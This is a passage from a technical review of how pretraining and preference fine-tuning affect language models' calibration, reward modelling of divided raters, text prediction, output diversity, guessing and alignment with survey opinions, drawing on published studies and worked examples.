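In their example, a model's top answer is right only 60% of the time on the questions where its confidence is 70%. An easy fix is to multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by 0.64 on those questions and rescale. This lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the average log loss by about 0.023 per question.

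A short calculation shows why this works in general. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence c, and let a be the share on which its top answer is right. Multiplying the top answer's probability by e^t and rescaling changes the average loss by

log(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t.

At t = 0 the adjustment changes nothing, and the slope of the loss is c − a. The loss curves upwards everywhere, so it is lowest at t = 0 exactly when c = a. If confidence and accuracy differ, some adjustment lowers it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping answers and any distribution of questions, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment, chosen separately for each confidence level, reduces its log loss.

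The theorem doesn't cover training, so to apply it to base models, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvements to make. They have only partial proofs of this, but the assumption is modest because a model can satisfy it and still be far from the best possible model.

A model writes one token at a time, so to make every Paris-type answer less likely, it must adjust the probabilities of "Paris", "It's" and "The" as first tokens, according to where each tends to lead. An improvement is therefore easy only if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts to write, though it doesn't have to identify the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues test this by checking whether a small add-on to the model can learn to predict that distribution from the question alone. This should be easy for the capital of France and hard for a maths problem whose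 answer emerges only after a page of working. The theory therefore predicts calibration for direct answers but not for answers after long written reasoning, and their experiments on open models largely fit this pattern.

In this theorem, "correct" means that an answer matches the data. If most texts on a subject repeat a misconception, a model that predicts them well will be confident in the misconception. The argument also covers SFT, which uses the same loss, but there "correct" means matching the responses that the demonstrators wrote.

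### Why reward does not have the same effect

Go back to the questions with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy. Suppose each has two plausible answers, the model cannot tell on which questions its top answer is wrong, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model gives its top answer with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

Lowering q from 0.7 to 0.6 improves the expected log loss but reduces the expected reward from 0.54 to 0.52. The expected reward rises with q up to q = 1, where the model is certain of its top answer but right only 60% of the time.

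The KL penalty limits this effect without correcting it. If a calibrated reference model has 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the average reward difference is 0.2, and the penalised optimum multiplies the reference odds of 1.5 by exp(0.2/β). Confidence rises to 65% at β = 1 and to 92% at β = 0.1, while accuracy stays at 60%. Because the penalty compares the tuned model only with the reference model, not with the right answers, it can preserve existing calibration but does nothing to create it.

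None of this proves that preference fine-tuning must miscalibrate a model. Nakkiran and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, but that their theory "does not preclude it". The equivalence applies to tuned models too. If raters reward only tone, and every factual answer earns the same reward, the penalised optimum keeps the reference model's odds between the answers, and therefore its calibration. If training also teaches the model to pick out the right answers, accuracy can rise along with confidence. Slocum and colleagues predict that the optimum will be badly calibrated, but this follows only if the rewards separate the answers more sharply than the model's accuracy justifies. The usual small values of β make this condition easy to meet, but it still depends on the rewards.

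### Calibration to facts and to raters

RLHF uses a proper loss once, when developers fit the reward model. Bai and colleagues tested the calibration of their reward models by comparing how often raters chose the higher-scored response with the rate implied by the score difference, which is 73% for a difference of 1. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the raters very well, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. A reward model's scores can therefore give accurate probabilities for what raters will choose. The next step, however, trains the language model to maximise those scores.

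Even if the language model reproduced the reward model's uncertainty, this would be uncertainty about which answer raters prefer. Slocum and colleagues call a model well calibrated when its outputs match the distribution of preferences in the population, which is different from being right as often as its confidence implies. If 80% of raters prefer one answer on each of 100 factual questions, and the majority is right on 50 of them, a model that matches the raters has 80% confidence and 50% accuracy, for an ECE of 0.30. For "Please suggest a drink", a model can still match the raters, but the second kind of calibration doesn't apply because there is no correct answer.

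### What one score per response leaves out

Suppose one group of raters has no preference between responses A and B and picks at random. In a second group, half feel strongly that A is right and half feel just as strongly that B is. Both groups choose A half the time, so a reward model fitted to either group gives A and B the same score. Yet a model that always answers A would suit everyone in the first group but only half of the second.

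Asking the same person twice would distinguish indifferent raters from committed raters who are evenly split, because indifferent raters repeat their choice half the time and committed ones always do. Hiring more raters would not help, since two people from the same group agree half the time in either case. Developers have rarely collected repeated judgments from the same person. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible.

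The strength of a preference also disappears. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but used this only to discard the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the information takes one unit of benefit from each of the 80% who don't need it and gives each of the other 20% twenty units, the average benefit is 3.2 units per student. But 80% of comparisons would still favour leaving it out, so after training at β = 0.1 the chatbot would hardly ever mention the grant.

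Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also say that a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they don't conclude that strong feelings should always count for more.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. It includes a user's income in the Pell Grant example, a rater's identity in any pooled dataset, and a momentary lapse of attention. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. The name comes from a voting rule that scores candidates in much the same way.

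The log loss is lowest when the scores correctly predict each response's average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up.

Suppose that 60% of raters like coffee best, then tea, then water, and that the other 40% like tea best, then water, then coffee.

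| | Wins against coffee | Wins against tea | Wins against water | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Tea | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Water | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most raters rank coffee first and none rank water first, but tea has a higher Borda count than coffee and therefore a higher reward. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters prefer tea to coffee, when only 40% do. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the tuned model suggests tea 95% of the time. If the raters had compared only coffee and tea, without water, it would have suggested coffee 98% of the time.

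No set of three scores can reproduce these choices. Coffee beats tea and water by the same margin, so tea and water would need equal scores, but every rater prefers tea to water. The test for an intrinsic loss assumed a reward model that reproduces the raters' choices without error. When raters are divided, such a model may not exist, however many comparisons developers collect.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose an option that wins every direct vote as a known defect that RLHF inherits from the Borda rule. That failure is not obviously a defect here, because every rater ranks tea first or second while 40% rank coffee last, and many people would call tea the fairer recommendation. The example also shows that a single score does not always favour the majority.

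Another inherited weakness is that raters can gain by lying. If the coffee drinkers claimed to prefer water to tea, tea's Borda count would fall to 40% and coffee would win with 60%. The comparison with voting is limited, though, because voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless different responses, and the ones raters see change during training.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

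As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Another version divides the range of scores into steps and predicts a probability for each step.

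A wide distribution should indicate that a response divides raters. Comparisons between A and B alone cannot establish this, because the formula gives 50% whenever the means are equal, whatever the spreads are. The evidence has to come from comparisons with other responses. If a response beats both excellent and poor rivals about half the time, a wide spread explains this better than any single score.

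The researchers tested the method on Bai and colleagues' comparisons, training the reward model on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness judgements without marking which were which. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves and attributed the rest to hidden context. With the version that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, the share from the responses was 89% for helpfulness data alone, 77% for harmlessness data alone and 53% for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture shows that the method detected the two standards behind its labels.

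They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25% of these prompts. For the new models, the rates were 31% and 32% when the researchers ranked responses by the mean of the distribution, and 20% and 13% when they ranked them by its first percentile, a deliberately pessimistic score. The new models were about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting which response raters found more helpful.

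This helps with harmful answers but may do little for minority views. The formula treats the scores of A and B as independent, so it cannot represent that the people who love A are the ones who hate B. Training the language model also still requires a single number per response. If that number is pessimistic, it penalises answers that divide people, so it would favour bland answers over ones that a minority values highly.

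### How much of the disagreement is noise

Slocum and colleagues themselves offer a defence of majority weighting. Their method performed best at settings well short of proportional representation, and they suggest that random error in the comparisons may be one reason. If so, favouring the majority helps because individual mistakes cancel out, as they do in a vote.

Suppose a thousand raters split 70:30 between two responses. If one response is better and each rater errs independently 30% of the time, the split leaves almost no doubt about which is better, and a model is right to give it nearly always. But if the 30% really do prefer the other response, the same model almost never gives the response they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues support the first reading by proving that when the noise has the same distribution for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their average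 benefit.

Papers in this debate often cite a disagreement rate of 37%. Slocum and colleagues give it as the rate of disagreement between annotators in Bai and colleagues' data. Xiao and colleagues also describe it as disagreement between annotators, but they attribute it to Ouyang and colleagues, and they attribute a 23% disagreement rate between annotators and researchers to Bai and colleagues. The original papers do not support either account.

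| Source | Who was compared | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% | about 37% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labellers with each other | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who produced no training data, with each other | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | 72% | 28% |
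| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with researchers | 77% | 23% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | 73% | 27% |

The 37% is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample. It does not measure disagreement among raters, which was between 23% and 28% where researchers measured it, against 50% for people choosing at random. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a different quantity, the share of pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged, which was 39% in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of responses.

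Some of the best evidence for noise comes from the summarisation work. Taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Either random errors or sincere disagreement could explain this gain. If everyone independently picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people agree 72% of the time, and a vote of three agrees with a fourth person 78% of the time. The percentages would be the same if, for every pair, 17% of people sincerely preferred the other summary. Stronger evidence for noise is that the researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, compared with 65% to 80% otherwise. Discussion doesn't usually resolve deep differences in values that quickly. But these were colleagues judging summaries by a shared standard, and discussion might not produce as much agreement on a subject like gun control.

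In the summarisation project, removing contested labels generally made the reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still better to include than to omit, and excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise found that training a reward model on comparisons with a range of agreement levels gave better results downstream. Disagreement is evidently not only noise, but the information in close calls may be about small differences in quality rather than differences between people.

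The argument that errors cancel also requires them to be independent, and some clearly are not. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, and a majority vote makes a shared mistake like this worse.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a similar problem with annotators who contradict themselves. In two preference datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing random errors with no consistent direction would have left the averages roughly unchanged. The inconsistent annotators may also have held different views, so the shift doesn't prove that their answers were worthless.

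Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' answers differ for more reasons than noise and real disagreement. Drawing on decades of survey research, they describe people who answer without having an opinion and people who form a preference on the spot, which a change of wording can reverse. Others have firm preferences but understand the question differently. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both will give the same answers next month. Repeating questions can identify the people without opinions, but only a clearer instruction will fix the misunderstanding. A single score per response mixes all of these with sincere disagreement, and making that score more precise is the right fix only for independent error.

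### Raters who favour familiar text

A further problem remains even if raters agree with one another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and reward it even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias and measure how typical a response is by its log-probability under the base model, which also serves as the reference model in their derivation. The reward is then

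r(y) = r_true(y) + w · log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the quality of the response and w is the strength of the bias. The penalised optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Since exp( (w/β) · log π_ref(y) ) is the same as π_ref(y)^(w/β), substituting the biased reward gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β ).

If raters have no bias, the exponent is 1 and equally good responses keep the odds they had in the reference model. Any positive w raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. With w = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 2, and a 60:40 preference for suggesting coffee over tea in the reference model becomes 69:31 after fine-tuning, even though raters think the drinks are equally good. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because it would reproduce the raters' bias.

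To estimate w, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The researchers estimated w at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates the value of 0.57 using the average log-probability per token, but its derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, so 0.57 has to be converted before it goes into the formula. For responses of 100 tokens, 0.57 per unit of the average is 0.0057 per unit of the total. The exponent is then 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 1.57 at β = 0.01. Using 0.57 without converting it would incorrectly give an exponent of 6.7 at β = 0.1.

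A small exponent can still have a large effect on whole responses, because their probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. By the lower estimate, a response one standard deviation more typical than another has 1.42 times the odds of winning a comparison. At β = 0.1 the optimum raises this to the tenth power, which multiplies the response's likelihood relative to the other by about 33, on top of any advantage it had in the reference model. But if two long responses differ by only one word, such as "coffee" or "tea", an exponent of 1.06 changes 60:40 to just 61:39. On these numbers, typicality bias would narrow the general style of responses much more than it would remove any particular opinion.

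The estimates may also overstate the bias. Responses matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and organisation, and a base model may well assign higher probability to clearer, better organised text. Some of the preference for familiar text that Zhang and colleagues measure could therefore be a preference for good writing. They also report that base models give the preferred response the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs across four datasets. This tendency is modest and could also partly reflect writing quality, and GPT-4 did the rating in one of the datasets.

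The loss from typicality bias is not intrinsic, because it depends on what raters like. Raters who preferred surprising text would make w negative and flatten the reference distribution. But a broader panel would not remove the bias if nearly everyone shares it. Typicality bias also gives no reason to expect the same narrowing from SFT, which involves no comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's outputs can be less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and dataset, and that SFT can bring their variety closer to the target's in both cases.

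## Base and tuned models compared on confidence and text prediction

The theory predicts that a base model's direct answers will be calibrated and that preference fine-tuning can spoil this calibration. Researchers can test both predictions without training new models, because several developers publish a base model alongside the assistant they built from it. The two models share an architecture, pretraining text and usually a tokenizer, so differences between them come from post-training or from how researchers prompt them.

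Comparing a base model with its tuned version does not show which part of post-training caused a difference. Llama 2 Chat went through SFT as well as RLHF, and many newer assistants have also gone through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The prompts usually differ too, since a base model needs a text to continue while a tuned model gets instructions in a chat format. Even the base model may have been trained on instructions, because some developers mix synthetic instruction data into the pretraining text (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025, *Information Capacity*). Yuan, Shao and Li also point out that several influential models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4, have no public base version. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models with at most about 70 billion parameters.

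### Early calibration results

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The base version of GPT-4 gave well-calibrated probabilities to the answers on multiple-choice questions, and post-training with RLHF made their calibration worse. OpenAI did not disclose the training method or how it built the dataset, so outsiders could not tell what the raters had rewarded or how much any other training stage had contributed to the change.

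Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, repeated the comparison on the open model Llama-2-70B and its chat version. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The chat model's probabilities were generally worse calibrated than the base model's. In a separate test of the chat model alone, they drew ten answers per question and took the share of the most common one as the model's confidence. The ECE of this measure was 0.15 on trivia, 0.27 on science and 0.41 on TruthfulQA.

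The TruthfulQA figure is weak evidence of damage from RLHF, because pretraining alone can make a model confident in common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would not expect even a base model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA.

Developers have published little on the subject since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each report gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration score.

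### Calibration across four model families

Nakkiran and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with more than 650 evaluations of base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Of the four question sets, GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mostly of competition-level math problems. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA were chosen because they were hard for earlier GPT models. Five answered examples at the start of each prompt showed the model whether to reply in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning.

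For each question, the researchers drew 50 responses at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They extracted most mathematical answers with a simple program and used another language model to group the rest. If 35 responses are Paris, 10 are Rome and 5 are Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. They used up to 10,000 questions per set and computed a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids sharp boundaries between confidence groups.

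Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy among these models, so a small model that gets most trivia questions wrong can still spread its answers in a way that reflects how often it is wrong. Earlier studies found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with size, but Nakkiran and colleagues saw no such improvement for free-text answers.

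When the same base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always correct but often led by only a modest margin. For example, if 30 of 50 responses to every problem are correct, the most common answer has a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 100%. This miscalibration appears before any post-training, so a study that compares a tuned model's reasoning with a base model's direct answers would attribute too much of the miscalibration to post-training.

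Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The exception was step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, where tuned models were underconfident too. They were overconfident when they reasoned step by step on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

The size of these errors depends partly on how hard the questions are. A model that gives the same answer all 50 times on every question has a confidence of 100%, so its calibration error equals its error rate, which is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.60 at 40% accuracy. A tuned model can therefore look well calibrated on an easy test because it is usually right, even if its confidence doesn't indicate which questions it gets wrong.

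Most of these comparisons treat post-training as a single step, but Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a version of it after SFT, and a version after both SFT and DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the calibration theorem, which covers the log loss used in pretraining and SFT but not the DPO loss. It also suggests that SFT did not cause most of the miscalibration in this case.

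The Mistral result shows that DPO can fail to preserve calibration in practice. But it comes from one model lineage, with one set of comparisons and one choice of settings, so it doesn't show that every DPO run will fail this way.

The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own output than when it came from the user. If so, a single calibration score for a tuned model reflects both the model and how the researcher presented the question.

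### Predicting human text

Calibration on questions concerns only a few words of output, whereas perplexity tests the whole distribution. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured the perplexity of Llama 2, OLMo and assistants built from them on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, web pages, scientific preprints, and BBC news stories published after the models' release. The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine.

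The same was true on instruction data and on conversations between people and chatbots. This is more surprising, because post-training prepares a model for chat. But preference fine-tuning trains a model to produce responses that raters like, not to predict the responses in a dataset. A tuned model can write better replies than the dataset contains and still give the dataset's replies a low probability.

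A tuned model could have higher perplexity simply because it assigns too much probability to its first choice, even if it still ranks the alternatives correctly. To check, Li and colleagues had Llama 2 predict the last word of narrative passages and counted how many wrong candidates it ranked above the right one. This score depends on the order of the candidates, not their exact probabilities.

| Model | Correct first guesses, base | Correct first guesses, tuned | Average wrong guesses, base | Average wrong guesses, tuned |
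|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.4% | 56.7% | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.6% | 66.5% | 6.2 | 8.6 |

The tuned models ranked the right word lower on average, so tuning had changed more than the sharpness of their distributions. The larger model's first guess was right almost as often as before tuning, but its average number of wrong guesses rose by about as much as the smaller model's, so size may not protect against this damage.

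Average perplexity can hide both gains and losses on particular kinds of text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 from Llama-7B to its chat version and by nearly 3 from OLMo-7B to a version trained with DPO. Yet the tuned models were better at predicting some kinds of text, such as conversational phrases and set expressions such as "have a word with". The Llama base model was better at predicting source attributions and archival formatting, and the OLMo base model was better at predicting particular names and rare words, such as "genus" in descriptions of fish. Part of the rise in perplexity therefore reflects a shift from other web text towards conversational language.

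Yuan and colleagues evaluated 56 open models on how well their predictions compress text, which amounts to measuring log loss. They also found that post-training worsened prediction of plain text, most of all in the latest models. Their score, information capacity, is the number of bits saved per token, minus a fixed offset, divided by the logarithm of the computation per token. For Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.1763 for the base model to 0.1600 for the tuned one.

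Those numbers are hard to interpret, but they can be converted back. The two versions of Seed-OSS have the same architecture, so the computation per token is the same, and the base-2 logarithm of that computation is about 35.9. If they also split text into the same tokens, the increase in log loss is

(0.17628 − 0.15995) × 35.9 ≈ 0.59 bits per token.

The base model's loss was 2.61 bits, or a perplexity of about 6.1. Adding 0.59 bits raises the perplexity by half, to about 9.2.

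Seed-OSS also has a second base version, pretrained without synthetic instruction data. It scored 0.17633, against 0.17628 for the version with instruction data, a difference of about 0.002 bits per token. Adding instruction data to a large body of ordinary text thus worsened text prediction very little, while the later post-training worsened it roughly 300 times as much.

Yuan and colleagues say this supports their view that advanced reinforcement learning does more damage than SFT. The comparison cannot establish that, because the tuned Seed-OSS model went through all of post-training, not just reinforcement learning. The amount of training, the lack of ordinary text in it, and SFT itself could all have contributed.

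*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares seven base models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families with their tuned versions. Each model continued conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs and task-oriented dialogues as the human speaker. Human text was about as predictable to the base models as their own samples. The tuned models' own samples were very predictable to them, but the human text was much less so, even though they were prompted to simulate a user.

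A model that matches human text must predict that text and its own samples equally well, but equal predictability does not prove a match. A model that gave every token the same probability would predict both equally badly. Kang and colleagues therefore added a second measure, MAUVE, which converts utterances into vectors and tests whether the human and generated ones fall in the same regions. A score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and on two sets of chatbot logs, and the tuned models scored substantially lower.

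### Concentration on the model's own text

Li and colleagues also found that when a tuned model continued text it had generated itself, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both human text and their own.

Li and colleagues counted how many tokens received a probability above one in a hundred million at each step. On human text, tuned models put slightly more tokens above this threshold than base models did, so they were not narrower by every measure. On their own text, they put far fewer above it. The extreme narrowing therefore depends on the context and appears mainly when a tuned model continues its own response.

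To see how this affects whole responses, the researchers drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts using nucleus sampling, which picks each token from only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9 for both versions of Llama 2 70B, 81% of the base model's four-token sequences were unique, compared with 44% of the tuned model's. Lowering the base model's total to 0.7 reduced its share to 49%, which made the comparison fairer.

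Even after this adjustment, the tuned model reused long stretches of text much more than the base model. For each prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the tuned model's responses on average. About a quarter of the responses shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. The researchers lined up the responses with software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences, and looked for passages of at least 30 characters that recurred in the same position. When the prompt was to explain gene editing, the tuned model's responses shared several such passages in the same order, with more varied wording in between. The base model's responses shared none.

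Counting unique short sequences can miss this kind of repetition, because varied wording between the fixed passages keeps the score high. Two models can score equally on variety of wording but differ greatly in how much their responses share an outline.

Li and colleagues call the recurring passages an implicit blueprint and suggest that the tuned model uses them to plan ahead. To support this, they trained a linear predictor on the internal activity of Llama 2 7B to guess tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. The predictor worked better on text the tuned model had written than on text the base model had written. But repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not the model plans ahead, so the result is better evidence of predictability than of planning. The fixed passages could also come from SFT on examples with a similar structure, since these comparisons do not separate the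 effects of SFT from those of preference fine-tuning.

### Whether acting must cost prediction

Li and colleagues argue that the two abilities inherently conflict. The opening of a long response has to suit what comes later, which random sampling makes difficult. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake that derails the response, a 300-token response has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A model can reduce this risk by keeping to passages whose continuations are predictable.

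Li and colleagues make the same point using reinforcement learning theory. Planning is useless if the next state is random whatever an agent does, and an agent that can choose its next state does at least as well as one whose choices sometimes fail. A model that acts by writing gains this control by making its own text less random. A model that predicts documents must instead keep some probability on everything people might write. They conclude that a model of fixed capacity must give up some of one ability to gain the other, even if training methods improve.

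When people continue a text in many different ways, a model cannot both match that variety and strongly favor one continuation after exactly the same text. Suppose there are ten equally common continuations. A model that matches them has an average loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. If it instead gives one continuation a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, its average loss is 4.06 and its perplexity is 58.

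However, settling on one way to explain gene editing to a user does not require a model to change its predictions in the middle of a BBC report. Base models already adjust their predictions to the kind of text they are continuing, so a tuned model could in principle narrow its own replies without narrowing its predictions of other text. The argument from planning explains why a tuned model's replies resemble each other, but its worse prediction of news and Wikipedia needs another explanation.

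Fixed capacity could be that cause, if learning to be an assistant uses up capacity that would otherwise serve prediction. Li and colleagues do not measure the size of this effect. The Seed-OSS comparison suggests that for instruction data it can be tiny, about 0.002 bits per token, when ordinary text remains in the training mixture. Instruction data alone does not make a finished assistant, so preference fine-tuning under the same conditions could worsen prediction more.

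A simpler explanation is that the standard preference objective has no term that preserves the prediction of ordinary text. The KL penalty covers only the model's responses to the training prompts, so changes to the shared weights can worsen its predictions of news without any penalty. If so, the damage is a side effect, and developers could reduce it by also training on ordinary text, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT.

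Existing tuned models seem to switch by context only in part. Their distributions are broader on human text than on text they generate, as switching would require. If they switched completely, they would also predict human text as accurately as the base model, but they don't. Li and colleagues found that a gap remained even after they trained both kinds of model further on the target text, which suggests that a missing cue doesn't fully explain it.

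Another option is to keep both models. Li and colleagues propose a system that decides when to call the base model and when to call the tuned one. Kang and colleagues built a version of this to simulate human speakers. The base model writes several candidate utterances, and the tuned model picks one but cannot edit it. The combined system's MAUVE scores were nearly identical to those of the base models, and its output was nearly as varied. It also reproduced the order in which people make requests and give information more closely than either kind of model alone. The system keeps the base model's abilities by keeping its weights, so it doesn't show whether a single network could do both jobs equally well.

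### Guessing and declining to answer

Users of a commercial assistant see whether it answers a question or admits that it doesn't know, but they rarely see token probabilities or 50 sampled answers to the same question. One way to score this behavior is the guessing rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

This rate covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and declines 1 has a rate of 90%. A model that gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 50%, even though it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

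The guessing rate also differs from calibration. A model that never declines has a guessing rate of 100%, but it can still be perfectly calibrated if how often it gives an answer across samples matches the probability that the answer is correct. A model with a low guessing rate can still be overconfident or underconfident when it answers.

A deployed assistant's guessing rate does not show what preference fine-tuning contributed. Some assistants have no public base version to compare with, and those that do differ from it by several stages of training. Comparing assistants with each other helps little, because each one's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, and those questions differ between assistants.

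Other parts of training could also encourage guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues' argument that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns nothing. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers scored this way would therefore teach a model to guess, even without human preferences. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Preference fine-tuning could also discourage guessing if raters penalised invented facts.

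Even with access to the base models, the comparison would be difficult. After five answered questions, a base model will normally continue with a sixth answer, whether or not that answer is likely to be right. Its uncertainty appears in how much its answers vary between samples, since models largely learn to decline questions during post-training.

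## Base and tuned models compared with human opinions and behaviour

Post-training may change how well models predict people's opinions and behaviour, as well as how well they predict documents. Researchers can test their predictions of people against the survey answers, choices in experiments and moves in games that social scientists collect. The results matter to social scientists who hope to try out a questionnaire or a policy on a language model before trying it on people.

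### Survey opinions

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues scored nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on how closely their answers to the Pew questions matched those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. Each of the 60 groups matched the public as a whole more closely than any of the models did. The scores below are for davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, and three of OpenAI's tuned models. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

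| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 (SFT) | text-davinci-002 (SFT) | text-davinci-003 (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |

Text-davinci-003 matches all three groups less well than davinci does, and the drop in score is larger for the very conservative (0.111) than for liberals (0.053). The base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards liberal, well-off and highly educated people, much like the labellers who judged responses for InstructGPT. AI21's tuned model hardly differed from the version before tuning (0.804 against 0.810 for moderates), so tuning does not always produce this lean, though AI21 may have trained the earlier version on instructions too.

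The table also suggests that preference fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference between davinci and text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-001 had gone through SFT only, and for moderates it already shows most of that difference. However, the columns are not successive stages of one model, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base.

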